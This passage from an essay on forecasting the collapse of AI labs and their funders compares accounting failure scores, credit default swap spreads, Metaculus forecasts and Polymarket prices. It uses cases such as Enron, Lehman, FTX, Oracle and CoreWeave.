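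The size of the improvement is less certain because at least half of the reports have the same ratio of debt to assets, 0.25, which looks like a placeholder for missing data. With better debt figures, the accounting baseline might have been stronger and the text might have added less.

The AUCs are probably also too high for all three models, because small companies' bankruptcies go uncounted and a model can do well just by ranking small companies as safe. The uncounted bankruptcies may also explain why a simplified version of Ohlson's score, which rates larger companies as safer, had an AUC of 0.454, slightly worse than chance.

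### What a warning is worth when failure is rare

With the text score included, 22 of the roughly 765 reports in the riskiest tenth of the test set of 7,647 came from companies that went bankrupt. That is 2.9%, or about 34 false alarms for every correct warning.

The test group happened to have more bankruptcies than the sample as a whole, 0.44% against 0.32%. At the lower rate, the chance is:

share of bankruptcies caught × base rate / share of companies flagged = 0.65 × 0.32% / 10% = 2.1%

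A company flagged in the riskiest tenth can still have about a 98% chance of getting through the year, even if the model has an AUC of 0.9 and nearly two thirds of bankruptcies fall in that tenth. The AUC doesn't show this because it measures how often the model ranks a failing company as riskier than a surviving one, regardless of how many there are of each. If bankruptcies were ten times rarer, the AUC could still be 0.9, but a flagged company's risk would be 0.2%.

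The same calculation shows that most companies with low Z-scores don't fail within a year. Altman found that 84% of the companies that defaulted between 1997 and 1999 had scored below 1.81, but so did about 20% of all industrial companies. If 1% of companies fail in a year, a company scoring below 1.81 has a 0.84 × 1% / 20%, or about 4%, chance of failing. This wasn't apparent in Altman's original sample because half of its companies were bankrupt.

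Outside the riskiest tenth, 12 of 6,882 companies (0.17%) went bankrupt, so a 2% risk is more than ten times as high. It would justify asking a supplier some questions and finding out who else could do the work, but not cancelling the contract.

The model's raw output makes every company look much more likely to fail than it is, because Zhang and colleagues weighted the bankruptcies to count as much in total as the far more numerous survivors when they fitted the model. This weighting helps with ranking, but anyone who wants a probability has to convert the ranking with a base rate, as above.

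### Enron and false accounts

Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Altman calculated its Z″ scores from the accounts available to investors at the time and converted them to credit ratings. The scores were equivalent to BBB at the end of 1999, the same as Enron's actual rating, and B by June 2001. KMV's model, which depends heavily on the share price, rated Enron AAA at the end of 1999, BBB a year later, and between B− and CCC+ just before the bankruptcy. The rating agencies kept Enron at BBB until shortly before the bankruptcy.

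Altman concluded that both models gave a clear early warning, although neither predicted the bankruptcy. That is fair, but the warning was modest, because about 3% of B-rated companies default within a year and in June 2001 Enron had five months left. Enron's accounts listed about $31 billion of liabilities, but the true figure was about $60 billion. Altman says both models would have shown severe distress with the correct figure.

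A score can miss a coming bankruptcy even when it is calculated from corrected accounts. The telecoms company WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002 after admitting that it had inflated its profits. Altman recalculated its score without the first $3.85 billion of false profits and still got the equivalent of a B+ rating. A further correction and a $50 billion write-off lowered the result to CCC+, which is weak but short of default. Altman blamed the collapse mainly on the revelation of the fraud, which cut WorldCom off from credit. Ratios calculated from past accounts do not measure how lenders will react to a scandal.

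### Accounts that AI companies publish

Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and TSMC have published regular accounts for years. CoreWeave has done so since 2025, and Anthropic has had to since it sold shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, and outsiders learn about its revenue mostly from press reports. For most of the 40 lab-years since 2020, outsiders could not have calculated a failure score for an independent lab.

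The financial accounts of big technology companies are of little help in predicting whether their AI work will continue. Ford and Volkswagen were solvent when they stopped funding Argo AI.

Z″ is hard to apply to a company like Anthropic because AI labs plan to lose money for years. Three of its four terms depend on past losses, current losses or the cash left after them, and new investment can outweigh the effect of those losses on the score.

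| Situation | Cash | Total losses to date | Z″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $20bn | $15bn | 2.3 |
| A year later, after raising $10bn from investors | $20bn | $25bn | 0.6 |
| A year later, after raising nothing | $10bn | $25bn | −10.5 |

The lab starts well above the distress line, with two years of cash left. A year later it is below the line even if investors have covered all its losses. The score collapses only after investors have refused to fund the lab, and by then everyone in the industry would know they had refused. A forecaster needs to estimate whether investors will pay next year, and the accounts do not contain that information.

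A warning is also less useful if almost every lab gets one. The text score raises a typical listed company's estimated risk when it uses phrases that are much more common among companies about to fail. These phrases include "net loss", "need additional capital", "supplier concentration" and "intense competition", which describe nearly every independent lab in good times and bad. If all of these labs land in the riskiest tenth, their being there doesn't help predict which one will fail.

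Anthropic's largest obligations will mostly be missing from the ratios in the standard formulas too. Its prospectus disclosed at least $475 billion of promised cloud purchases, but accounting rules generally keep a promise to buy future services off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers them. Because these obligations are disclosed, unlike Enron's hidden debts, an analyst can add them by hand.

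Models that use share prices avoid some of these problems, because the price reflects what investors expect. But they can estimate the least risk just before a crash. The average Z-score of US industrial companies roughly doubled to almost 10 by 1999, mainly because share prices had soared. In 2001, companies defaulted on 9.8% of US high-yield bonds by value, close to a record. A forecaster who relied on share prices during an AI boom could make the same error.

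The most useful figures for now may be simple comparisons of what a company must pay with what it earns. CoreWeave's net interest bill was $640 million in the second quarter of 2026, five times its operating income even before deducting costs such as staff share awards. In the third quarter the bill rose to $846 million and the company lost $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). CoreWeave plans to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, against revenue of about $13 billion, so it depends on lenders and investors for most of the money.

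In November CoreWeave ruled out new unsecured borrowing for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). The company reports its accounts four times a year, while the price of its existing debt can change on any trading day.

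## What credit markets say about AI companies

Investors who fear that a company will not repay its debts can buy a credit default swap (CDS), a contract that works like insurance on the company's bonds. The buyer pays the seller a yearly premium, called the spread, usually for five years. If the company goes bankrupt or misses a payment in that time, the seller covers the loss on the bonds and the buyer stops paying. Traders quote spreads in basis points, each a hundredth of a percentage point, so insuring $10 million of bonds at 288 basis points costs $288,000 a year.

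### Turning a spread into a probability

Suppose a company's yearly hazard rate is h, and its bondholders would get back a share R of their money after a default. For each dollar insured, the seller expects to pay out about h × (1 − R) a year. To break even, the seller has to charge a spread s equal to that payout:

s = h × (1 − R), so h = s / (1 − R)

Traders usually assume that the recovery rate, R, is 40%. With a spread of 288 basis points, the hazard rate, h, is then 2.88% / 0.6, or 4.8% a year. If the hazard compounds continuously, the chance of a default within five years is 1 − e^(−5h), or about 21%.

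That was the spread in mid-October 2026 for Oracle, which builds and rents out data centres for OpenAI. KSL's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters story, called it a record. The story also reported spreads of 424 basis points for SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, and more than 1,000 for CoreWeave. The same formula gives five-year default probabilities of 30% for SoftBank and 57% for CoreWeave.

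The formula assumes a constant hazard over five years. A five-year spread can't distinguish a company that may well default next spring from one with the same total risk distributed evenly until 2031. Prices of one-year contracts would help, but fewer people trade them.

The result also depends on the assumed 40% recovery rate. After Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, an auction valued its bonds at less than 9 cents on the dollar. If bondholders recover less, each default costs the seller more, so a given spread implies a lower chance of default. CoreWeave's record spread of 1,314 basis points implies a 67% chance of default within five years at a 40% recovery and 52% at a 10% recovery. CoreWeave's bondholders could recover little because the company has pledged many of its chips to other lenders, who would get paid first.

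When default looks likely, sellers of credit default swaps ask for part of the money upfront. Hedgeweek's *AI debt concerns fuel surge in credit default swap trading* reported that in October a buyer insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt for five years paid $1.82 million upfront and $125,000 a quarter. If CoreWeave doesn't default in that time, the buyer will have spent $4.32 million and received nothing. If it defaults after one year and bondholders recover 40%, the buyer will have spent $2.32 million and will receive $6 million.

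### The rise in spreads during 2026

Oracle's spread reached 198 basis points on 27 March and was back at that level in mid-July. It rose to 288 by mid-October and 322 a few days later. On 4 December it reached a record 385, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. The table gives the latest spreads for Oracle and five other companies, and the default probabilities they imply assuming a 40% recovery rate.

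| Company | When (2026) | Spread (basis points) | Implied yearly hazard | Implied chance of default in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | October | 101 | 1.7% | 8% |
| Meta | October | 108 | 1.8% | 9% |
| SpaceX | October | 226 | 3.8% | 17% |
| SoftBank | mid-October | 424 | 7.1% | 30% |
| Oracle | 4 December | 385 | 6.4% | 27% |
| CoreWeave | 25 November | 1,314 | 21.9% | 67% |

The Nvidia figure was a record at the time, but it predates Jensen Huang's resignation. It also measures only Nvidia's ability to repay its debts. Nvidia could lose access to TSMC's factories and stay solvent for a long time while its customers went without chips.

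BNN Bloomberg's *Why are credit default swaps unnerving AI investors?* (2026) attributed the October rise to higher interest rates and doubts about when, or whether, spending on data centres will pay off. It added that none of the companies concerned had defaulted or signalled that they might. According to Hedgeweek, AI-related borrowing was about $466 billion in 2026 up to October, compared with $101 billion in the same part of 2025.

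CoreWeave is the extreme case. Prior (2026) reported in *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* that its customers have signed contracts worth $132.5 billion. But its shares lost about half their value in the two months after September, and its bonds due in 2031 yielded roughly 18%. The November spread implies about a 20% chance of default within a year, close to the 26% that corresponds to CoreWeave's Z″ score, which had looked too harsh for a company with so many signed contracts.

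Bond prices give a rough check on CDS prices. A bond's yield should be close to the safe interest rate plus the company's CDS spread. Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% on 4 December, and subtracting its CDS spread leaves 4.6%. The same calculation for CoreWeave leaves 4.9%. These figures are close enough to suggest that bond and CDS prices reflect about the same default risk for each company.

### Why real default rates are lower

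The break-even assumption in the formula is wrong, because sellers of insurance want a profit. Suppose an insurer charges $1,000 a year to cover a $300,000 house that has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down in any given year. The expected loss is $600 a year. Dividing the price by the value of the house gives a chance of 1 in 300, which is too high.

The figures in the table have the same bias. They are risk-neutral probabilities, meaning the probabilities that would make the price fair if investors didn't mind risk. Investors actually demand extra payment for bearing risk, especially when the losses would come in a slump, along with losses on everything else they own. *Corporate Credit Risk Premia*, in the Review of Finance, defines this extra payment as whatever a seller of protection receives beyond compensation for expected default losses.

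Bond prices can imply far more defaults than actually occur among safe companies. Ong's *Problems & Solutions* reports that about 0.9% of companies that started with an A rating had defaulted within seven years, according to Moody's records, while bond prices implied 8.6%. *Bond prices, default probabilities and risk premiums*, by Hull, Predescu and White, also found that the default rate implied by bond prices was almost ten times the actual rate for A-rated bonds. The ratio was much lower for riskier bonds, at about five for Baa (Moody's equivalent of BBB), two for Ba, 1.2 for B and 1.3 for Caa.

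These ratios allow a rough correction. Nvidia's implied hazard lies between those that Hull and colleagues found for A and Baa bonds, so its 8% falls to 1% or 2%. Oracle and SoftBank lie between Ba and B, so Oracle's 27% falls to about 14% to 23%, and SoftBank's 30% to about 15% to 25%. CoreWeave's 67% falls only to a little under 60%. The ratios come from ordinary companies more than twenty years ago, and the extra payment varies a lot over time and between companies, so the corrected figures for the safer companies could easily be off by half.

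Even after correction, the Oracle figure is far higher than its credit rating implies. S&P rates Oracle BBB−, one notch above junk. Companies rated BBB have defaulted at about 0.14% a year, or under 1% over five years. A risk premium can't explain a gap that wide, so either investors or S&P have misjudged Oracle. Dubitsky (2026) argues in *AI Patient Zero* that Oracle's rating should be about six notches lower, mainly because of some $300 billion of lease and equipment commitments on top of its debt.

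### Hedging and thin trading

Spreads also rise when many people want protection at once, whether or not default has become more likely. A bank that has lent heavily for data centres may buy CDS to stay within its own limits on exposure to one borrower. Hedgeweek found that funds worried about technology shares were using CDS as a cheaper substitute for put options, which pay out when a share price falls.

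Weekly trading in credit default swaps on seven large technology companies, including Oracle and Nvidia, grew from under $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September. That is only about $260 million per company per day, small enough that a few large buyers can raise the price.

Such hedging distorts low spreads much more than high ones. If it accounted for 50 of Nvidia's 101 basis points, the implied five-year probability of default would fall from 8% to 4%. Taking 50 basis points off CoreWeave's spread would lower its probability by only about two points. Small changes in the spreads of Nvidia, Meta or Amazon are therefore weak evidence about default. CoreWeave's spread is too large for hedging to explain much of it.

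### Default is not the same as losing service

Standard CDS contracts on US companies pay out after a bankruptcy or a missed payment, and either could happen to CoreWeave without its data centres being switched off. Prior reported that banks were preparing in late November to sell a $4.5 billion loan secured on CoreWeave's chips and its contract with Meta. They expected to offer lenders a yield of 7% to 7.5%, less than half the 18% on CoreWeave's bonds. The plan only makes sense if lenders expect the chips to keep earning money from Meta after a default.

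LoPucki and Doherty found that 30% of large public companies that attempt a reorganisation disappear. If the same share of CoreWeave defaults would end the company, and its real default risk is about 16% a year, its chance of disappearing is about 5% a year. Another company might then buy the data centres and keep them running, so the relevant risk for customers who rent computing power from CoreWeave would be 5% or less, compared with 16% for its bondholders.

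### Do prices move before ratings?

Credit ratings are the obvious alternative to market prices, but prices usually move first. Lee, Naranjo and Velioglu (2018), in *When do CDS spreads lead?*, studied 3,470 changes in S&P's ratings and watch lists for US companies between 2001 and 2013. They found that the prices of credit default swaps (CDS) contained information about a company's credit that its share and bond prices lacked. This information passed from CDS to bonds, particularly for companies without listed shares. Chava, Ganduri and Ornthanalai (2012), in *Are Credit Ratings Still Relevant?*, found that once traders could buy CDS on a company, its shares reacted significantly less to a downgrade, presumably because investors already knew most of the bad news.

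Share prices often react faster still. *News‐Specific Price Discovery in Credit Default Swap Markets* found that share returns robustly lead changes in CDS prices, with very little evidence of the reverse, even among the most heavily traded contracts. CDS prices were particularly slow to reflect news that affects all companies. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, which concerns periods when the important news is about one company's credit. For a listed company in ordinary times, the share price is probably the quicker signal.

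Oracle's credit default swap (CDS) spread first reached 198 basis points more than three months before S&P cut the company's rating to BBB− in July. S&P explained that it had kept underestimating how much Oracle needed to spend upfront on AI, according to *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* (Zhao, 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The spread has almost doubled since then, and S&P has not changed its rating.

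None of these studies measures how often a high spread comes before a collapse. Spreads differed greatly before the failures of Lehman Brothers and Silicon Valley Bank, two of the best-known sudden failures.

Lehman, a US investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Its credit spread was below 50 basis points at the start of 2007. The spread jumped above 400 in March 2008, when Lehman's rival Bear Stearns nearly failed, and was around 300 for much of that summer. Lehman's shares lost three quarters of their value between January and the end of August. Investors therefore had about six months of warning, but S&P still rated the company A the day before the bankruptcy.

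However, the prices did not show when Lehman would fail. A spread of 300 basis points implies a default hazard of 5% a year. On the last trading day before the bankruptcy the spread was roughly 700, which implies 12% a year, or about 0.2% for the following week. The spread on Morgan Stanley, another investment bank, was a false alarm. It passed 1,000 basis points within a month of the bankruptcy, higher than Lehman's had been, but the bank survived with new capital from the US government and a Japanese bank.

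Investors had about a day's warning before Silicon Valley Bank failed. It had no widely traded CDS, so its share price was the main market signal. The shares fell by about two thirds in 2022, when technology companies and banks were both doing badly, but rose about 16% between the end of that year and 8 March 2023. On 9 March, after the bank announced a loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital, the shares fell 60% and the run began. Regulators closed the bank the next morning. Moody's had rated its parent company A3 until 8 March.

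The losses that led to the bank's failure were already public. Its 2022 accounts listed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its entire equity. Investors evidently assumed that depositors would stay, and the price reflected that assumption until depositors left. Lehman's troubles built up over more than a year, so investors had time to lower the price in stages. A market price is likely to be a useful warning when a company is slowly running short of money, and a poor one when the company depends on customers or lenders not panicking.

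### Labs and funders without a price

Most of the institutions that AI safety depends on have no credit default swaps (CDS). OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are private. Models based on share prices need a good estimate of volatility, and Anthropic's shares have too short a history to provide one because the company went public only in late 2026. Alphabet and Meta have CDS spreads, but both could repay their debts and still close an AI lab. SpaceX's spread covers its rocket and satellite businesses as well as xAI.

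Forecasters can watch companies that would suffer if a private lab failed. For OpenAI, the natural choices are SoftBank, because of its stake, and Oracle. Dubitsky estimates that about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion of contracted future revenue depends on OpenAI. BriefTea reported that Oracle's credit spread rose 21 basis points on 4 December after news that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. That added about 1.3 percentage points to Oracle's implied five-year chance of default.

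Estimating OpenAI's chance of failure from Oracle's chance of default is much harder. If Oracle would default only if OpenAI failed, and then only half the time, Oracle's 27% would imply a 54% chance that OpenAI fails within five years. If Oracle could just as easily default because it borrowed too much, as Dubitsky fears, the same 27% is compatible with a much lower chance for OpenAI. The same problem applies to SoftBank, which owns many other things and has large debts of its own. A sudden rise in both spreads on the same day is decent evidence of bad news about OpenAI, but neither spread gives OpenAI's probability of failure.

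Amazon is the closest proxy for Anthropic in credit markets, but it could lose its whole stake in Anthropic and still comfortably pay its debts, so its credit spread would barely reflect the risk of Anthropic failing.

Foundations such as Coefficient Giving do not sell bonds or shares, so nobody trades contracts on their survival. Coefficient's money comes mainly from a Facebook fortune, but Meta's credit spread is a poor guide to that fortune's value, because lenders get paid before shareholders. Meta's shares lost almost two thirds of their value in 2022 without any default. A grantee would learn more from the share price, though it can't show whether the donors are about to change their minds.

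## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets can cover a private lab or a foundation even if nobody trades its debt. On a platform such as Metaculus, volunteers state probabilities and the website scores them once the outcome is clear. On a prediction market such as Polymarket or Kalshi, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, and people often read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. The usual way to test that reading is to check whether about 30% of the contracts at that price pay out. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) applies this test to temperature contracts.

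### The forecast for FTX

Metaculus had a question on almost exactly the way FTX failed. *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets* (2021) opened on 24 May 2021 and covered the period to the end of 2022. Thirty-nine people made forecasts before forecasting closed on 22 March 2022, with the community forecast at 2% and a range of 1% to 5%. FTX stopped paying its customers in November 2022, and Metaculus resolved the question as Yes on the 14th.

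William MacAskill, a philosopher who advised the FTX Future Fund, gave a lower figure of 1.3% for the March 2022 forecast in *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024). The 1% quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum after the collapse is probably the same number, rounded. The 1.3% may have come from a second forecast that Metaculus used to publish, which gave more weight to people with good track records. The difference hardly matters, since a 10% forecast would have scored far better than either.

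The forecasters' 2% chance over the remaining nine months is equivalent to about 2.6% a year, almost the same as the 2.7% base rate estimated from closures of very large crypto exchanges. Some people close to FTX privately gave higher odds.

The published score suggests that the crowd had been more worried earlier on. Metaculus gave the community forecast a baseline score of −272. This score compares a forecast with a 50% guess, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, and for a yes-or-no question the formula is

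baseline score = 100 × (ln p − ln 0.5) / ln 2

where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A 50% forecast scores 0, and full confidence in the right answer scores 100. A constant 2% on FTX would have scored −464. Metaculus averages the score over the whole time a question is open, and a constant forecast would have had to be 7.6% to earn −272.

If the crowd stood at 2% for the last third of the ten months, it must have averaged about 15% before that. Any time before the first forecast counts as zero and would lower the 15% estimate, but only a gap of about four months would explain the whole difference.

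Some of the fall was reasonable, because less time remained for a default. At a steady hazard of 5% a year, the chance of a default by the end of 2022 would have been 7.9% on the day the question opened and 3.9% on the day it closed.

A bigger problem was that forecasting closed nearly eight months before the collapse. Terra/Luna, Celsius, Three Arrows Capital and Voyager had not yet failed, so nobody could raise a forecast after seeing similar firms collapse. The 2% is therefore good evidence that in early 2022 few people expected a default, but it doesn't show what the same people would have said in October.

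A second score, the peer score, compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. The community forecast usually beats most of its own members on this measure, but on FTX it scored −21.7, which means the individual forecasts were typically about a quarter higher than the community median. A median doesn't depend on how high the highest forecasts are. If 20 forecasters say 2% and 19 say 30%, the median is 2%. This is useful protection against careless answers on most questions, but for rare failures it can discard the forecasts of people who noticed something.

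### Binance, Coinbase and a very small sample

Metaculus also ran *Will Binance default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets* and *Will Coinbase default on an obligation to hand over their users’ assets*, with the same deadline. The community forecast was 5% for Binance (51 forecasters, range 2% to 7%) and 3% for Coinbase (72 forecasters, range 1% to 6%). Forecasters rated FTX the safest of the three, but the ranges overlapped so much that the ranking was weak.

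If the exchanges' risks were independent, the three forecasts together implied about a 10% chance that at least one would default. This was a sensible warning about crypto exchanges, but the crowd divided the risk between them badly. Neither Binance nor Coinbase collapsed in 2022. If both count as survivors, the log scores of the three forecasts add up to −3.99. Giving each exchange 3.3% would have scored better, at −3.47.

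The other two forecasts have no official score, though, because Metaculus resolved both questions as ambiguous. The wording made this likely, because an exchange with millions of users will sometimes refuse a withdrawal, and on a strict reading one wrongful refusal might have been enough for a Yes.

The Coinbase question also shows how much the choice of average matters. The Metaculus page gives a mean of 6.9%, more than twice the median of 3.0%. The mean isn't necessarily better, since a few people who enter 50% without thinking will also raise it.

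Metaculus asked two more questions once FTX was in trouble. *Will any remaining FTX depositor withdraw any amount of tradeable assets* (2022) opened on 10 November and resolved as ambiguous, with 30 forecasters and an overall forecast of 61.8%. *Before 2023, will FTX.US default or suspend payment*, about FTX's American exchange, resolved as Yes, with 67 forecasters and an overall forecast of 99%. That forecast earned a baseline score of only 4.7, although a constant 99% would normally earn 99. When a question resolves early, forecasts score zero for the time between the outcome and the planned closing date, so the forecasters were probably right for only about a twentieth of the scheduled period.

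Three of these five questions have no usable outcome, and one came after the failure had begun. The crowd did badly on the one remaining question, but a single question can't show whether Metaculus is well calibrated on the failure of institutions.

MacAskill treated the FTX forecast as evidence against prediction markets. One commenter objected that Metaculus is a poll of its users, not a market, and another replied that it is an unusual poll, since it scores and rewards users for accuracy. The distinction matters because forecasters on Metaculus had little to gain from investigating FTX's finances.

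Weak incentives for volunteer forecasters don't fully explain the failure to predict FTX's collapse, because traders could have profited from predicting it. They could have bet against FTT, the token that FTX issued, and another commenter thought that people could have made tens of millions of dollars by predicting the collapse. The practical way to place that bet was on Binance, which meant leaving money on another crypto exchange and paying to keep the position open. But the potential profit was large enough to give professional traders good reason to investigate, and FTT did not crash until the last days.

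### What a price of 2.9% means

In May 2026 a Polymarket contract that pays out if OpenAI announces bankruptcy before 2027 cost 2.9 cents, according to PolymarketScan's *Will OpenAI announce bankruptcy before 2027?*. The price would have been about the same if every trader had thought bankruptcy impossible, so it doesn't imply a 2.9% chance.

A trader betting against bankruptcy buys the "No" side for 97.1 cents and receives $1 at the end of December if OpenAI survives. The profit is 2.9 cents, or 3.0% over seven and a half months, which is about 4.7% a year. Oracle's and CoreWeave's bond prices imply a safe interest rate of 4.6% to 4.9%. Even a trader who was certain that OpenAI would survive would therefore have earned only about what a government bond pays. Because the trader also risked something going wrong at Polymarket, nobody had much reason to push the "Yes" price lower.

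A price of 2.9% corresponds to a true chance close to zero if traders demanded that interest rate, and to 2.9% if they ignored interest. The starting estimate for a typical frontier lab, 1% to 3% a year, comes to 0.6% to 1.9% over the same months. The price is compatible with that whole range, so it can't narrow the estimate.

The contract also attracted very little money. Traders had exchanged $10,713 over its lifetime, and about $2,000 was available to trade against. Someone who took all of it at 97.1 cents would have made about $60 by New Year. The other contracts in the same group show what prices look like at such low stakes.

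| Company | Price of bankruptcy before 2027 | Total traded |
|---|---|---|
| MicroStrategy | 6% | $55,946 |
| Lovable | 8% | $35,636 |
| Beyond Meat | 45% | $12,324 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | $10,713 |
| Anthropic | 23% | $4,476 |
| Workhorse | 44% | $131 |
| Perplexity AI | 10% | $0 |
| Rivian | 20% | $0 |

Anthropic's price of 23% was eight times OpenAI's, and nothing known about the two companies justified the gap. Buying "No" at 77 cents would have returned 30% by the end of the year if Anthropic survived, and the company sold shares to the public in the autumn. The prices for Perplexity and Rivian are offers that nobody had accepted, so they aren't useful as forecasts.

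Research on elections gives some idea of how much trading a market needs for its prices to be reliable. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tested forecasting models by calculating what an investor would have earned by trading on Kalshi using each model's probabilities. No model made money on the presidential contests, which drew more than $200 million, and returns on the Senate races were within a few cents of zero. One model clearly beat Kalshi in 24 House district races. Those contracts were six days old, and together they drew less than the $424,000 traded on which party would control the House. They averaged under $18,000 each, about the size of the OpenAI contract. The House sample is too small to rule out one lucky week, but it fits the idea that prices become reliable only when traders can make enough money by correcting them.

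### Bias at low prices

Bettors have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern known as the favourite–longshot bias. If Polymarket bettors did the same, contracts on sudden failures would be overpriced even in busy markets. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) tested for the bias in 588 million Polymarket trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. It compared the price of each purchase with the contract's final payout. For example, a contract bought for 8 cents returns 1,150% if the event happens and −100% if it doesn't.

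Purchases below 10 cents lost money on average or made money on average, depending on how the two economists combined them.

| Method of averaging purchases below 10 cents | Average return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% |

An event here is a group of related contracts, such as the list of companies that might go bankrupt before 2027. Longshots tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts, which dominate the average when every contract counts equally. Returns were also worse in the events that attracted the most longshot money, which dominate when every dollar counts equally. The bankruptcy list has many contracts, so the positive average for the typical event offers little reassurance about its prices.

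The favourite–longshot bias also varies by subject. In politics, bets on longshots lost 16% per contract and 46% per dollar. In sports they gained on both measures, though with wide margins of error. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) cites the bias across about 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, and cases of the reverse bias in American baseball and ice hockey betting.

Polymarket lists the OpenAI contract under science and technology. Longshots in the technology category lost 20.7% when every contract counted equally, with an interval from 5.6% to 35.7%. At a price of 2.9%, that loss implies a true chance of about 2.3%. Finance longshots lost 72.4% per dollar but only 2.6% per contract, and the larger loss would imply a chance of 0.8%. These corrections are crude because they come from all contracts priced below 10 cents, but they are small compared with the uncertainty about interest.

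A small error in probability can cause a large percentage loss. Suppose one contract costs 1 cent and its true chance is 0.5%, while another costs 9 cents and its true chance is 10%. The returns are −50% and +11%, an average loss of 19%, even though the average price is a quarter of a percentage point too low. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found a similar pattern when every contract counted equally: cheap contracts lost money on average but paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. The bias is therefore serious for gamblers but minor for most people who read prices as forecasts. For sudden failures, its importance is somewhere in between, because a quarter of a percentage point is large when the true risk is 1%.

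It isn't clear why the bias exists. A small group of habitual gamblers doesn't seem to explain it. The tenth of accounts with the strongest past taste for longshots made 27% of the next month's purchases of cheap contracts, but they lost at about the same rate as other longshot buyers. Experienced accounts and buyers in markets without reported fees also lost money on longshots. When every contract counted equally, losses were greatest at prices of 20 to 25 cents, the range in which Anthropic's bankruptcy contract was priced.

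### A bet on an AI crash

Bankruptcy is only one way for a lab to fail. If another company licensed OpenAI's models and hired most of its staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection, the bankruptcy contract would pay nothing. Forecasts of an industry-wide crash are even harder to word, as a private bet in 2025 shows.

An opponent of AI development bet a market trader that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. The trader would receive $5,000 if there was no crash and pay $25,000 if there was one. They defined a crash as revenue below set levels at two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business.

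These odds break even at a probability of one in six, or 16.7%, but neither side believed that number. The opponent put the chance of a crash at about 25% and so expected to gain $2,500 on average. The trader put it at about 4%, mostly from the risk that one of the companies would collapse through fraud or internal turmoil, and expected to gain $3,800. Any odds implying a probability between 4% and 25% would have looked attractive to both. The opponent later lowered the estimate to one in eight, which turned the expected gain into an expected loss of $1,250.

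The bet was over within months. By early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had apparently each already earned more than the crash level for the whole year, so Nvidia alone could not have settled the bet. One observer said the trader would win even if a solar storm knocked out all electronics until December, and the trader asked for payment.

The opponent had expected a crash to hit investment first, with subscription revenue mostly holding up. The agreed test measured revenue, so CoreWeave's slide in the autumn of 2026, for example, could not have affected the result. The trader was right about revenue, but the outcome is weak evidence about the danger of a funding crisis, the most likely way for a money-losing lab to fail.

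Revenue appealed to both sides because it could be checked. Whether an industry is in trouble is closer to what people want to know, but someone has to judge the answer. Forecasters who care about service could ask a narrower question that can still be checked, such as whether customers will be unable to use a lab's main product for seven days in a row.

### Markets on personal scandals

Some of the worst surprises come from individuals. After FTX collapsed, Nathan Young, a forecaster in the effective altruism movement, proposed markets on whether a named public figure would suffer a scandal bad enough to make people regret their association. *Mantic Monday* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gave two reasons to want them. People could check the price before getting close to someone. After a scandal, the old price would also help settle whether the warning signs had been clear.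 Friends who claimed they could not have known would have a point if the price had been 1%, but not if it had been 66%.

Young put up some of these markets and took them down after several prominent people objected. Others then opened their own on Manifold, a prediction market that ran on play money.

One worry is that somebody could cheaply push a price up to ruin a reputation. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, tested this with the permission of Manifold's chief executive, Austin Chen. At 4:50 one afternoon, Alexander spent about $2 worth of play money to move a market on a scandal involving Chen from 4% to 95%. By 5:30 other traders had brought it back to 4%.

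The test is encouraging about crude attacks. But as Alexander pointed out, a real attacker might make many small bets to move the price by a few percentage points, which nobody would notice. The test also covered only attempts to raise a price, and a fraudster has a stronger motive to keep it low. If honest traders had a few thousand dollars to bet, holding a price at 3% when it should be 15% would cost a few thousand dollars, and Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, was worth about $20 billion on paper. Defenders of these markets reply that such bets would look suspicious and give easy profits to anyone who investigates. That defense works only if the profits are worth an investigator's time, which play-money profits are not.

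Another objection is that traders may believe a false accusation, and the market then attaches a probability to it. Alexander answered that people believe false rumours anyway, and a price at least makes the belief visible. The wording of the market's question is a harder problem. A market that resolves only on a criminal conviction will stay low even for somebody whose guilt is widely known, since few cases reach court. If one person's opinion decides the outcome instead, that person may treat a high price as evidence for the accusation.

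Scandal markets would be most useful if people with inside knowledge traded on them, and there is some reason to think they would. The fourth most successful trader in Manifold's market on whether Chen would find a girlfriend in 2022 appears to have been the girlfriend. Trading on a colleague's fraud carries more risk, because a pattern of bets can identify the trader.

A Manifold market connected with FTX opened on 5 October 2022, a month before the collapse. It was apparently about whether Bankman-Fried would be convicted of a crime. By late November it had 251 traders, most of whom presumably joined after news of the collapse.

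### Whether forecasting deserves its funding

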